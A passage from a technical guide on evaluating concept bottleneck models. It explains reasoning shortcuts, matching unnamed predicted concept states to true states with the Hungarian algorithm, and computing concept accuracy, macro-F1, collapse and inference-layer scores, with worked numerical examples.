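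Inference layers based on probabilistic logic always satisfy extremality. The usual inference layer of a CBM, which computes weighted sums and turns them into probabilities, satisfies it only for some weights. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that the layer satisfies extremality if, for each combination, the weights favour one label strongly enough and differ little among the remaining labels. Such a layer never outputs a probability of exactly 1, so it can only approach the perfect fit that the theorem requires. In a CBM that the researchers trained on digit addition, the condition held for 95% of the pairs of combinations with different labels, and the largest violation was about 0.001 in probability.

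Digit addition meets the theorem's other requirements when the model processes the digits separately and the training data contain all pairs. If the extractor mapped two digits, say 3 and 5, to the same concept, the inference layer would receive the same input for 3 + 3 and 5 + 3 and would get at least one of the sums wrong. So the extractor must map the ten digits to ten different concepts, and the labels then determine the inference layer's output for every pair.

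### What a count leaves open

A positive count shows that a model could fit the labels with wrong concepts, but not how likely training is to produce such a model. Some solutions are more likely to result from training than others, so training might almost always produce the single shortcut in one task and rarely produce any of a million in another. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that their models tend to learn simple solutions that merge many states. A count of zero doesn't guarantee good concepts either, because training may not reach a perfect fit. Even if it does, the theorem requires a perfect fit to the whole data distribution, and a finite set of images represents only part of that distribution.

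The count also depends on which concepts the developers choose. Finer concepts can add shortcuts because there are more states to confuse. Coarser concepts can reduce the count, but they no longer determine the label if they leave out something that matters for it.

With real images, both assumptions can fail. A pedestrian may be hidden behind a van, so the image doesn't determine the concept. Two dashcam images may have the same 21 concept values but different correct actions, perhaps because the concepts record that there is a car ahead but not its distance. Marconato and colleagues show that when the concepts don't determine the label, the best-fitting models may be ones that no mixture of definite maps can describe, so we learn little about them by counting those maps. For this reason, countrss covers every task in rsbench except BDD-OIA, the one with real dashcam images. A developer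 can run it on the synthetic version, which has the same rules, but the result applies to real driving only as far as the assumptions hold there.

Finally, the count does not depend on how the extractor recognises a concept. If pedestrians and zebra crossings always appear together in the data, an extractor that detects only the crossing still maps true states to the correct predicted states, so the count does not include it as a shortcut.

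## Matching predicted states to true states

If a model learns a concept without labels, its predicted states have no names. For a shape concept with three states, the outputs could be called A, B and C, and an evaluator can't mark them right or wrong before deciding which shape each letter stands for. To decide this, the evaluator compares the outputs with the withheld labels and pairs predicted states with true ones, which is called matching. Careless matching can give a good extractor a low score, and matching when it isn't needed can hide a serious error.

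### When to match

Evaluators need to match predicted states to true states when the model has learned its own inference layer and received no concept labels. Bortolotti and colleagues call the concepts of such a model "anonymous". Suppose the model outputs B for every circle. An evaluator who reads B as "square", only because B is second in the list of predicted states and "square" is second in the list of true states, would wrongly mark all of those outputs as errors.

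When a fixed rule gives every state a name, however, matching is a mistake. In the rsbench task with four binary digits, the eight solutions that get every label right average 50% concept accuracy, because most of them swap 0 and 1 in some positions. Matching the states separately at each position would raise all eight to 100% and hide the shortcut. Similarly, a driving model that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" would get a perfect score after matching but would still fail when used in the ambulance. Marconato and colleagues point out that concept collapse, the share of states that a model never predicts, cannot detect a swap of 0 and 1 either, because the model still uses both states.

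Bortolotti and colleagues describe one matching procedure for all the models they tested, including one that had the true rule. For that model, any renaming of the predicted concepts that raises the score counts a real error as correct, so its concept scores may be too high.

Concept labels also fix names. If a model had labelled examples of 3, 4, 8 and 9 in training, the evaluator should keep those four names and match only the other six digits. Text can fix names too. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) compares its own model, whose concepts have no names, with one that took its digit concepts from CLIP, using captions such as "this image contains the digit 4". The unnamed concepts need matching, but if the concept with that caption responds to 9s, the evaluator should count it as an error.

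### Matching concepts and matching states

With several concepts, the evaluator may have to work out which concept each output represents, as well as what its states mean. The rendered scenes that Bortolotti and colleagues used contain objects with a colour (eight states), a shape (three), a material (rubber or metal) and a size (large or small). If a model outputs four unnamed concepts with the same numbers of states, the evaluator can identify colour and shape by counting states, but has to use the outputs themselves to tell material from size, because both have two states.

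One way to pair the outputs with the true concepts is to find the best matching of states for each possible pair, then choose the pairing with the highest total agreement. Call the two unclear outputs U and V, and suppose there are 100 objects. Under the best matching of states, U agrees with the true size of 90 objects and the true material of 55, while V agrees with the size of 60 and the material of 80. Pairing U with size and V with material gives 170 agreements, and the reverse gives 115, so U is matched to size and V to material.

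Putting all 15 states into one pool would be simpler but can give incoherent results. One state of U might be matched to "large" and the other to "metal", so that U described size for some objects and material for others. Pooling also gives the evaluator about 1.3 trillion possible matchings, compared with 1.9 million if the states of a concept must stay together.

If every concept is a yes-or-no output, matching concepts is the same as matching states. The model of De Santis and colleagues has only such outputs, so it treats a digit as ten separate concepts ("is a 0", "is a 1" and so on).

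The model's architecture can limit which matchings are possible. If one extractor processes both images in the digit task, its output A has to mean the same digit in both positions. The evaluator should therefore pool the two positions and choose a single matching of outputs to digits.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has sorted 100 images of shapes into three unnamed states. The table shows how many images of each true shape ended up in each state:

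| True shape | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 40 | 8 | 50 |
| Square | 27 | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| Triangle | 16 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 43 | 12 | 100 |

There are six ways to give the three letters three different names:

| A | B | C | Images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| circle | square | triangle | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| circle | triangle | square | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| square | circle | triangle | 27 + 40 + 3 = 70 |
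| square | triangle | circle | 27 + 1 + 8 = 36 |
| triangle | circle | square | 16 + 40 + 1 = 57 |
| triangle | square | circle | 16 + 2 + 8 = 26 |

The best one-to-one matching gives 70, but an evaluator who skips the matching and reads the letters in order gets 7, which would suggest that the model is far worse than guessing.

A many-to-one matching lets several predicted states share a name. The simplest kind names each predicted state after the most common true shape in it. A becomes "square" (27 images), and both B and C become "circle" (40 and 8), so 75 images are correct, five more than before. However, no predicted state is now named "triangle", so the model gets every triangle wrong.

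Two states can reasonably share a name when the model has split one true state in two. If it puts sevens with a crossbar in one state and plain sevens in another, both states mean "7", and a one-to-one matching would count one of them as wrong. But a many-to-one matching can't be reversed, and Bortolotti and colleagues need the reverse to test the inference layer. They translate the true concepts into the model's own states, feed them to the inference layer and check the labels that come out. For the digit task they do this for all 100 pairs. The many-to-one matching above would leave no state to feed in for a triangle.

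### The Hungarian algorithm

Checking every one-to-one matching is easy for three states, but ten digits have 3,628,800 matchings. Choosing the best one is a standard assignment problem, like giving each of ten workers a different job. Evaluators usually solve it with the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. Its running time grows only with about the cube of the number of states.

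The algorithm looks for the lowest total cost, so the evaluator first turns the overlap counts into costs, here by subtracting each count from the largest one, 40. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Subtract the smallest cost in each row from the whole row.
2. Subtract the smallest remaining cost in each column from the whole column.
3. Look for a set of zeros with exactly one in each row and each column. If there is one, it is the best matching.
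4. Otherwise, cover all the zeros with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible. Subtract the smallest uncovered number from every uncovered number, add it wherever two lines cross, and return to step 3.

For the shapes, the numbers for A, B and C change like this:

| True shape | Costs | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 38, 0, 32 | 38, 0, 32 | 38, 0, 19 |
| Square | 13, 38, 39 | 0, 25, 26 | 0, 25, 13 |
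| Triangle | 24, 39, 37 | 0, 15, 13 | 0, 15, 0 |

The only zero in the Square row is under A, so Square is matched with A. Triangle is then matched with C, its other zero, and Circle with B. This is the matching with 70 correct images. The subtractions don't change which matching is best, because every matching uses exactly one number from each row and each column. Subtracting 13 from the Square row, for example, lowers the total of all six matchings by 13.

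### Correlations instead of counts

Bortolotti and colleagues use the same algorithm but maximise Pearson correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. For a true state that occurs in R of N images and a predicted state that occurs in P of them, with n images in common, it is

r = (N × n − R × P) / √(R × (N − R) × P × (N − P)).

For Circle and B, this gives (100 × 40 − 50 × 43) / √(50 × 50 × 43 × 57), or 0.75. The full set is:

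| True shape | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | −0.82 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Square | 0.59 | −0.48 | −0.17 |
| Triangle | 0.35 | −0.38 | 0.05 |

The best matching is again A for square, B for circle and C for triangle, with a total of about 1.4. The second-best matching has a total of about 0.9.

Matching states by overlap counts and by correlations can give different results when one state is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 dashcam images contain a pedestrian, and a model outputs Y for 9 of them and for 50 of the other 90, and X for the rest. If Y means "pedestrian", 49 images are correct, compared with 51 if X does. Counting overlaps therefore matches X to "pedestrian", although the model outputs X for only one image with a pedestrian. Using correlations matches Y instead, because Y is much more common with pedestrians (90%) than without (56%). Correlations are therefore the better choice for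 rare states, even if they result in slightly lower accuracy. If the model never predicts a state, the correlation formula gives zero divided by zero, so evaluators have to set the value themselves, most simply to zero.

Correlations also work for concepts with graded values, such as the sleeve length of a pullover. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove that, under certain conditions, a model can recover such concepts from classes of images, up to reordering and an invertible change to each concept's scale. They measure success with the mean correlation coefficient, the average correlation between true and recovered concepts. This score can understate success because Pearson correlation only measures linear relationships. For example, if a model outputs the cube of a value spread evenly between −1 and 1, it loses no information, but the correlation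 is only 0.92.

### Greedy matching by predictability

Some models represent a concept with several numbers, so a simple count or correlation can't match learned concepts to true ones. In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) match them by how well each learned concept predicts each true one. For every pair, they train a small network with 32 hidden units to predict the true concept from the learned one, then measure its AUC on unseen data. For a yes-or-no concept, the AUC is the probability that the network scores a random image with the concept higher than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

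The method then matches the learned and true concept with the highest AUC, removes both from the lists, and repeats until every true concept is matched. Any extra learned concepts are left unmatched.

Such a greedy procedure never revises an early choice, so it can miss the best overall matching. Suppose a model puts 75 red images into two states, 40 in A and 35 in B, and all 25 blue images in A. Matching the largest overlap first labels A "red" and leaves B for "blue", with 40 images correct. The Hungarian algorithm labels B "red" and A "blue", with 60 correct. The Hungarian algorithm could also use the same AUC values, which take the most computation, so there is little reason to prefer the greedy procedure when the number of concepts is small.

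### Several units for one annotation

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) extends many-to-one matching to models with far more units than annotated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites another network's internal activations as a long list of units, called latents, only a few of which are active for any image. The researchers trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 latents and compared the latents with annotations of birds and everyday scenes.

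For each annotation, they first choose the latent whose active images overlap best with the annotated ones. They then set aside the annotated images it covers and choose the latent that best fits the rest. An image counts as positive if any chosen latent is active on it. They stop after three latents, or sooner if another would not improve the F1 score.

For "circle" in the shapes example, the procedure would first choose B, with an F1 of 0.86, and then add C, which raises the F1 to 0.91. Adding A would lower it to 0.67, so the procedure stops. For both "square" and "triangle", it would choose A first. Using the same predicted state twice is acceptable for annotations that can be true together, such as a bird's wing colour and belly pattern, but it does not give one answer per image when the true states exclude each other, as shapes and digits do.

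Klotz and colleagues motivate the method with the example of a striped belly, which is split between a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies. Recognising a striped belly would require both latents to be active, but their procedure accepts either one. The procedure is better suited to a concept split into separate cases, such as cars seen from the front and cars seen from the side.

They report that sets of latents consistently match better than single latents. For raw F1 scores, this is partly a result of the procedure, which can begin with the best single latent and adds others only if they help. To compare autoencoders of different sizes fairly, the researchers subtract the score that an untrained autoencoder of the same size reaches with the same procedure. Single latents and sets have separate baselines, and sets still score higher after the baselines are subtracted.

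### Leaving states unmatched

A one-to-one matching with equal numbers of states gives every state a partner, even if none fits. In the shapes example, the matching paired C with "triangle" based on three images, although eight of C's twelve images show circles. To avoid this, the evaluator can add dummy states to the assignment problem. Each true state gets a dummy partner with a fixed value and is matched to it if no available predicted state has a higher value.

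When the scores are correlations and the dummy value is 0.1, Triangle is matched to its dummy because its correlation with C is only 0.05. This raises the total from 1.39 to 1.44 and leaves C unnamed. The number of correct images falls from 70 to 67. The 12 images in C must still count as errors, since excluding them would raise accuracy to 76% (67 of 88) and reward the model for meaningless outputs. The evaluator should also choose the dummy value before seeing the scores.

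Dummies solve the problem of unequal numbers as well. If a model has 12 states for ten digits, two of them stay unmatched.

### Chance levels after matching

Choosing how to match predicted states to true states after seeing the true labels can raise a model's accuracy, even if the model is useless. For a concept with two states, the two possible matchings are correct on opposite sets of images, so their accuracies add up to 100% and the better one is at least 50%. A model that is wrong about every image under one matching therefore scores 100% under the other.

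With K states, the best one-to-one matching is correct on at least 1/K of the images. In the shapes example, three of the six matchings (7, 36 and 57 correct) together use every cell of the table exactly once, so their counts add up to 100, and at least one of them must be a third of that or more. The other three (4, 70 and 26) also add up to 100. The best many-to-one matching has a higher minimum, the share of the most common true state, because matching every predicted state to circle gets 50 images right.

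These floors hold only if the evaluator chooses the matching that gets the most images correct and scores it on the same images. Matching by correlation gave 49% in the pedestrian example, and a matching chosen on separate data can score even lower.

The floor is the worst possible result, and a random model usually does better. To find its expected score, the evaluator can shuffle the true labels:

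1. Keep the model's outputs as they are, and deal the true labels out to the images at random. This preserves how common each state is but breaks any connection between outputs and labels.
2. Repeat the whole matching and scoring procedure on the shuffled labels.
3. Do this many times, for example 1,000, and record the average and the spread.

If an image has several concepts, its labels should move together, so that the true concepts remain as strongly related as they were.

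For the shapes, the average expected by chance is about 41 correct images with one-to-one matching and just over 50 with many-to-one matching. The model gets 70 and 75 respectively, well above chance in both cases. Both scores are about halfway from chance to 100, so the five-image lead with many-to-one matching comes from the extra freedom it gives the evaluator.

That freedom grows with the number of predicted states. If a model had a separate state for each image, a many-to-one matching would be correct on every image. Klotz and colleagues likewise found that untrained autoencoders score higher the more latents they have. An untrained network is often a stricter baseline than shuffled labels, because even random weights respond to differences between images.

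A model can beat chance without having learned the states. In the digit task, an extractor that outputs 1 for every odd digit and 0 for every even one has learned only parity. If all ten digits are equally common, it is still correct on 20% of them, while chance is about 10% for a large test set.

### Why renaming cannot separate merged states

Some researchers train models without concept labels, then use matching to recover what the learned concepts mean. Marconato and colleagues warn that this works only if the model has learned the true concepts up to renaming, which they consider unlikely to happen by chance.

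When an extractor merges states, its output no longer distinguishes them. State A contains 27 squares and 16 triangles, so naming it after either shape mislabels the images of the other. The many-to-one matching already picks the most common shape for each state, so no naming can get more than 75 of the 100 images right. The parity extractor can never exceed 20% for the same reason.

Looking only at a concept's strongest examples can miss a merger. To show what their concepts mean, De Santis and colleagues display the images that activate each one most strongly, seven per concept in one case. They identified one concept as "two" and another as "six" this way in a model that adds two digits. If the squares in A happened to activate it most, all seven images would be squares, and the display would not reveal the 16 triangles.

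Predicted states can also be compared with true states without naming them. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of concepts from different language models by checking, for each pair of inputs, how far the two groupings agree on whether the inputs belong together. In the shapes example, the true shapes and the predicted states agree on this for 75% of all pairs, compared with about 53% for shuffled labels. This kind of score is useful for comparing two groupings that both lack names, but an engineer could not use it to find out whether the model recognises triangles.

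### What a trained classifier measures

An evaluator could go beyond renaming and train a classifier, usually called a probe, to predict the true concepts from the model's concept scores. This often gives much better results, because the probe can use differences in the scores that don't change the model's predictions. Suppose the parity extractor gives "1" a probability of 0.97 for images of a 7 and 0.91 for images of a 3. It predicts 1 for both, but a probe can learn to map 0.97 to 7 and 0.91 to 3. The probe's accuracy measures how well someone could decode the true concepts from the scores, even though the model itself still treats 7 and 3 as the same digit.

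Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues constructed an extreme case with 3,000 examples and five yes-or-no concepts. They gave each concept a score between 0.95 and 1 if it was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. They then divided each range into 16 bands and used the choice of band to encode the other four concepts. Rounding a score to 0 or 1 gives the correct value of its own concept, but a sufficiently flexible probe could recover all five concepts from any one score. Every pairing of a score with a concept would then look like a perfect match, so matching by predictability would be arbitrary.

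Klotz and colleagues measured the gap on real images, using the results of linear probes trained on their autoencoders' input activations as an upper bound. On the bird data, the matched latents scored well below this bound for every type of autoencoder they tested. The activations therefore held much of the information about the annotations in a form that no single latent or small set of latents captured.

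Probes are still useful for ordinary networks and for detecting leakage. Probe accuracy should appear separately from concept accuracy, along with the probe's type and the number of labels it needed.

### Which matching to use

| Situation | Matching | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule or concept labels name every state | None | Renaming would excuse real errors |
| Concept labels name some of the states | Keep those names and match the rest one-to-one | Score the labelled states separately |
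| No names, equal numbers of states | One-to-one, with the Hungarian algorithm | Use correlations if some states are rare |
| Some states may have no counterpart | One-to-one with dummy states | Count images in unmatched states as errors |
| The model may have split true states | Many-to-one, reported beside one-to-one | Check for true states that no output stands for |
| Several unnamed concepts | Match the states for each pair of concepts, then the concepts | Keep the states of one concept together |
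| Concepts represented by several numbers | By predictability, preferably with the Hungarian algorithm | A flexible probe can make wrong pairs look good |
| Many latents, annotations that can be true together | A small set of latents for each annotation | Subtract the score of an untrained model |
| The question is what information the scores contain | A trained probe | Do not report the result as concept accuracy |

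## Computing concept accuracy, macro-F1 and collapse

Once the predicted states have names, the evaluator can score them against the withheld labels. Here are the 100 shapes again, with the states renamed by the one-to-one matching and the columns reordered so that correct predictions lie on the diagonal:

| True shape | Predicted circle (B) | Predicted square (A) | Predicted triangle (C) | Total |
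|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 40 | 2 | 8 | 50 |
| Square | 2 | 27 | 1 | 30 |
| Triangle | 1 | 16 | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 43 | 45 | 12 | 100 |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix. Concept accuracy, macro-F1 and concept collapse each reduce it to one number, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Concept accuracy for one concept and for many

For a single concept, accuracy is the share of images on the diagonal, here (40 + 27 + 3) / 100 = 0.70. With K concepts and N images, there are three variants:

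- Accuracy of concept k: A_k = (images in which concept k is correct) / N
- Mean concept accuracy: (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_K) / K
- Whole-vector accuracy: (images in which all K concepts are correct) / N

Papers usually use "concept accuracy" to mean the mean accuracy across concepts, as Koh and colleagues do. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also reports whole-vector accuracy, which it calls "overall concept accuracy".

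If the four scenes in the driving task are equally common, the faulty model has a mean concept accuracy of 0.625, because it gets "red light" right in three scenes and "pedestrian" right in two. It gets both right in only two scenes, so its whole-vector accuracy is 0.50. You can't tell from either number that the model never detects a pedestrian, so the accuracy of each concept matters too.

The gap between the two averages grows with the number of concepts. If a model has 20 concepts, each correct 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all 20 right in 0.95²⁰ of the images, or about 36%. If the errors are not independent, the whole-vector accuracy can be anywhere from 0%, when every image has exactly one wrong concept, to 95%, when all the errors fall in the same 5% of images.

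Errors on the bird data cluster within photographs. In *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, an ordinary CBM has a mean accuracy of 96.4% over 112 attributes. If its errors were independent, fewer than 2% of photographs would have no mistakes, but 36.4% have none. The paper's own model, which scores combinations of attributes together, has a mean accuracy of 97.3%, less than one point higher, but gets every attribute right in 71.3% of photographs. In the photographs where it makes mistakes, it gets more than 10 attributes wrong on average, compared with about 6 for the ordinary CBM.

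Which average to use depends on how people will use the concepts. A doctor who reads one finding at a time cares about the accuracy of that finding. If the inference layer adds up several digits, one wrong digit makes the sum wrong, so whole-vector accuracy is more relevant. With 112 attributes, however, whole-vector accuracy gives a prediction with one wrong attribute the same score as a prediction with 50 wrong.

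### F1 scores for the worked example

F1 can be computed directly from the confusion matrix. For each state, it is

F1 = 2 × correct / (row total + column total).

For circles, this gives 2 × 40 / (50 + 43) = 0.86. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over the states. The table below compares the one-to-one matching with the many-to-one matching, which names C "circle" instead of "triangle":

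| Score | One-to-one | Many-to-one |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for circle | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| F1 for square | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| F1 for triangle | 0.19 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Renaming C raises accuracy but lowers macro-F1. Of the 12 images in C, the new name makes the 8 circles correct and the 3 triangles incorrect, a net gain of 5. Accuracy is the share of all images that are correct, so it rises by 5 points.

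Macro-F1 gives every state equal weight, however common it is. The 8 extra circles raise the F1 for circles by only 0.05, because the model already found most circles. Losing the 3 triangles lowers the F1 for triangles by 0.19, because the model no longer finds any. The sum of the three F1 scores falls by 0.13, so macro-F1, their average, falls by 0.04.

Neither measure is wrong. If the shapes were road signs and the triangles were warnings, a model that never outputs "triangle" would be worse than one that finds 15% of the triangles, although 15% would still be too few.

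### Macro, micro and weighted averages

scikit-learn's *f1_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, offers several ways to average F1 scores. Three of them matter here:

- *Macro* gives every state the same weight.
- *Weighted* gives each state a weight proportional to the number of images that truly show it. For the shapes, this is 0.68 with one-to-one matching and 0.67 with many-to-one matching.
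- *Micro* adds up the correct predictions, false alarms and misses over all states before computing a single F1.

If every image has exactly one true and one predicted state, micro-F1 equals accuracy, so reporting both adds no information. They are equal because each error is a false alarm for one state and a miss for another. For the shapes, micro-F1 is 2 × 70 / (2 × 70 + 30 + 30) = 0.70, the same as accuracy.

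"Macro-F1" has two meanings. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) notes that some researchers average the F1 scores of the states, while others average precision and recall over the states and then compute one F1 from those two averages. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) gives the second definition. For the shapes, the difference is small (0.59 against 0.60), but the choice of definition can change which model looks better.

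Suppose again that 10 of 100 dashcam images contain a pedestrian. One model outputs "pedestrian" for 90 images, including all 10 that contain one. Another never outputs "pedestrian".

| Model | Average of the F1 scores | F1 of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs "pedestrian" for 90 images | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Never outputs "pedestrian" | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Computing F1 from the averaged precision and recall inflates the score of the model with many false alarms. That model has perfect recall for "pedestrian" and perfect precision for "no pedestrian", and averaging combines these strengths even though they belong to different states. Here, macro-F1 means the average of the states' F1 scores, as in scikit-learn.

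### Averaging over states or over concepts

With several concepts, the evaluator can average F1 over all states at once, or first within each concept and then over the concepts. Suppose a model for the rendered scenes has an F1 of 0.20 for each of the eight colours and 0.90 for each of the seven states of shape, material and size. Averaging over all 15 states gives 0.53, because more than half of them are colours. Averaging over the four concepts gives 0.73. The average over concepts is usually easier to interpret, because it doesn't depend on how finely the developers divided colour.

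For yes-or-no concepts, the evaluator also has to decide whether "absent" counts as a state. In their driving tasks, Bortolotti and colleagues compute F1 only for "present" and average it over the 21 concepts. For digits and coloured shapes, they average over all states. If the four scenes are equally common, the faulty driving model's F1 is 0 for "pedestrian" and 0.80 for "red light", which averages 0.40. Including the F1 scores for "no pedestrian" and "no red light", both 0.67, raises the average to 0.53. For rare concepts, F1 for "absent" is nearly always high, so including it hides failures to detect them.

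### States missing from the test set

If a state occurs in the test set but the model never predicts it, its F1 is 0, as with "triangle" under the many-to-one matching. That 0 has to stay in the average because the model has missed every example of the state.

If a state is missing from the test set, macro-F1 depends on the software settings. By default, scikit-learn averages over every state that appears in the true labels or the predictions. Suppose a digit test set contains no 9s and a model has an F1 of 0.90 for each of the other nine digits. If the model never predicts 9, its macro-F1 is 0.90. If it predicts 9 for a single image, the average includes a tenth F1 of 0, and macro-F1 drops to about 0.81.

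The evaluator can avoid such jumps by listing the states to include. A sensible list includes every state that occurs in the test set and omits the others, which the report should name. Predictions of omitted states still count as errors because they lower the recall of the true states.

The same setting also affects macro-F1 when the matching leaves a predicted state unnamed. With C unnamed, the F1 scores for circle, square and triangle are 0.86, 0.72 and 0, and macro-F1 is 0.53. If the evaluator labels C's images "none" and keeps the default setting, the software counts "none" as a fourth shape with an F1 of 0, and macro-F1 falls to 0.40.

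### Turning probabilities into states

Before computing accuracy or F1, evaluators have to convert the extractor's probabilities into definite states. If the states are mutually exclusive, as digits are, evaluators usually choose the most probable one. For yes-or-no concepts, they need a threshold, and many use 0.5, as in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024).

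A threshold of 0.5 makes sense if the model learned from concept labels. If it learned only from task labels and has a learned inference layer, 0.5 need not be the boundary between "present" and "absent". Suppose an extractor outputs 0.4 for every image with a pedestrian and 0.1 for every other image. The inference layer can learn to distinguish the two values, but the F1 for "pedestrian" is 0 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1 at a threshold of 0.25.

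The evaluator can choose a threshold for each concept on the matching data and then apply it to the scoring data. Choosing either the thresholds or the matching on the scoring data would inflate the score.

AUC depends only on how the scores order the images, so it needs no threshold and can rank models differently from accuracy. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained several CBMs on the bird data with a separate set of attribute labels for each photograph. An ordinary CBM had a concept accuracy of 80% and an AUC of 64%. A version that computed each concept from one small patch of the image had lower accuracy (75%) but higher AUC (70%). It was better at ranking photographs by how likely they were to show an attribute, but made more errors once the scores became yes-or-no answers.

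AUC is a poor guide to the answers a user will see, though. The extractor with outputs of 0.4 and 0.1 has a perfect AUC, but a display that lists every concept above 0.5 would never include "pedestrian".

### What a constant guess would score

A concept score means little without knowing what a model could get by always giving the same answer. For a concept that is present in a share p of the images:

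| Constant answer | Accuracy | F1 for "present" |
|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | 1 − p | 0 |
| Always "present" | p | 2p / (1 + p) |

If each of 20 independent concepts is present in 5% of the images, always answering "absent" gives a mean accuracy of 95% and a whole-vector accuracy of 36%. The 20-concept model described earlier has the same figures, so you can't tell from these two accuracies alone whether a model has learned anything.

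F1 is a better guide for rare concepts but can make a model look better than it is when a concept is common. A model that always answers "present" gets an F1 of 0.10 if the concept is in 5% of the images, but 0.67 if it is in half of them and 0.95 if it is in 90%.

Always answering "circle" for the shapes gives an accuracy of 0.50 and a macro-F1 of 0.22, while the model scores 0.70 and 0.59. The evaluator should report this baseline next to the chance level from shuffled labels.

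A perfect extractor may also score well below 100%. Saralajew and colleagues compared the annotators' labels for each bird photograph with the majority labels for its species. The labels matched in only about 82% of cases, and in about 84% even when the annotators were most certain. An extractor that reproduced the annotators' labels exactly would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82% against the species labels.

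### Concept collapse

Models that merge states often stop using some of them altogether. Bortolotti and colleagues measure this with concept collapse, which rsbench defines as

collapse = 1 − p / m,

where p is the number of different states that the model predicts at least once on the test set, and m is the number of different states that occur among the true labels, the predictions or both. A collapse of 0 means that the model uses every state. The digit extractor that outputs only 0 and 1 uses two of ten states, so its collapse is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

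In the confusion matrix, p is the number of columns with at least one image. The formula in the paper's main text counts columns, but the version in the appendix has the wrong index and appears to count rows. The accompanying explanation makes clear that rows are true states and that p counts predicted ones. Counting rows would make the score useless. If a model called every shape a circle, all three rows would still contain images, and the collapse would be 0 instead of 0.67.

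In the worked example, collapse is 0 because all three columns contain images, even though the model labels 16 of the 20 triangles as squares and only 3 as triangles. Collapse doesn't reflect these errors because a state counts as used if its column contains at least one image, whatever that image shows. If the parity extractor output each of the digits 2 to 9 once in a test set of 12,000 images, its collapse would fall from 0.8 to 0 while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

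Collapse can't detect swapped states either. In the rsbench task with four binary digits, collapse was about 0.01 for both the neuro-symbolic model and the CBM, even though their concept accuracy was about 50%. High collapse is therefore good evidence that a model has merged states, if the test set contains them, but low collapse is not evidence that its concepts are correct.

With several concepts, rsbench can treat each combination of states as one state. Suppose a model outputs "red" for every square, "blue" for every circle and "yellow" for every triangle, whatever their true colours. The collapse of each concept is 0 because the model outputs all three colours and all three shapes, but its collapse over combinations is 0.67 because it outputs only three of the nine combinations.

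The choice of m matters when measuring collapse over combinations of concepts. The 21 yes-or-no concepts of the driving task have 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible combinations, while the synthetic test set has only 1,464 images. If m included every possible combination, even a perfect model would have a collapse above 0.999. Counting only combinations that occur avoids this, but combinations that the model makes up also count. If the test set has 100 true combinations, a model that outputs only 50 of them has a collapse of 0.5, and so does a model that outputs 100 combinations that are all absent from the true set.

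### Scoring the inference layer

When a model learns its own inference layer, the evaluator also needs to check that layer. Label accuracy isn't enough, because a wrong layer can compensate for wrong concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore test the layer separately on the true concepts. Their score is F1(β), where β is the inference layer's map from definite concepts to labels. For example, if the model's state 4 stands for 7 and its state 0 for 2, they translate the digits 7 and 2 into (4, 0), feed that to the layer as if the extractor had given those states probability 1, and compare the layer's label with the correct one, "odd". F1(β) is the F1 of these labels over all the combinations tested.

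The translation has to use the same matching as the concept scores. In the two-bit sum task, an extractor that swaps 0 and 1 still leads to correct sums if the inference layer computes 2 minus the sum of its inputs. With translation, (0, 0) becomes (1, 1), the layer outputs 0, and all four sums are correct. Without it, the layer would output 2 for (0, 0) and 0 for (1, 1), and the model would seem to get half the sums wrong.

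F1(β) can be low even if the model gets every label right. Suppose the parity extractor works with a learned inference layer in the digit task. During training, the layer receives only the four pairs that can be made from 0 and 1. The test uses all 100 pairs of states, and the layer's answers to the other 96 are more or less arbitrary. If half of those are right, the layer gets 4 + 48 = 52 out of 100, and F1(β) is about 0.5. The low score shows that the layer hasn't learned the rule for ten digits, but it doesn't mean that the layer makes mistakes on the inputs it actually receives.

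A high F1(β) doesn't show that the concepts are right either, because the extractor affects the test only through the matching. If developers supply the true rule as a fixed inference layer, the layer is correct by definition, and Bortolotti and colleagues leave F1(β) blank.

Scoring familiar and unfamiliar combinations separately helps, as is done for the digit task whose training data leaves out pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one. If an inference layer is right for all 75 pairs in the training data and for half of the 25 missing ones, its overall accuracy is 87.5%, which hides that it is only guessing on the missing pairs.

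Larger tasks have too many combinations to test them all. The rendered scenes allow about 86 million combinations of two to four objects, and Bortolotti and colleagues tested a random sample of 100. At that sample size, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

### Reporting the scores

A single average can't show which states a model confuses, so the evaluator should publish a confusion matrix for each concept, with labelled rows and columns. Adding row percentages helps. In the shapes example, they show that the model labels 80% of triangles as squares, which can't be seen from the macro-F1 of 0.59 or the collapse of 0. With many yes-or-no concepts, a table of each concept's precision, recall, F1 and frequency takes up less space.

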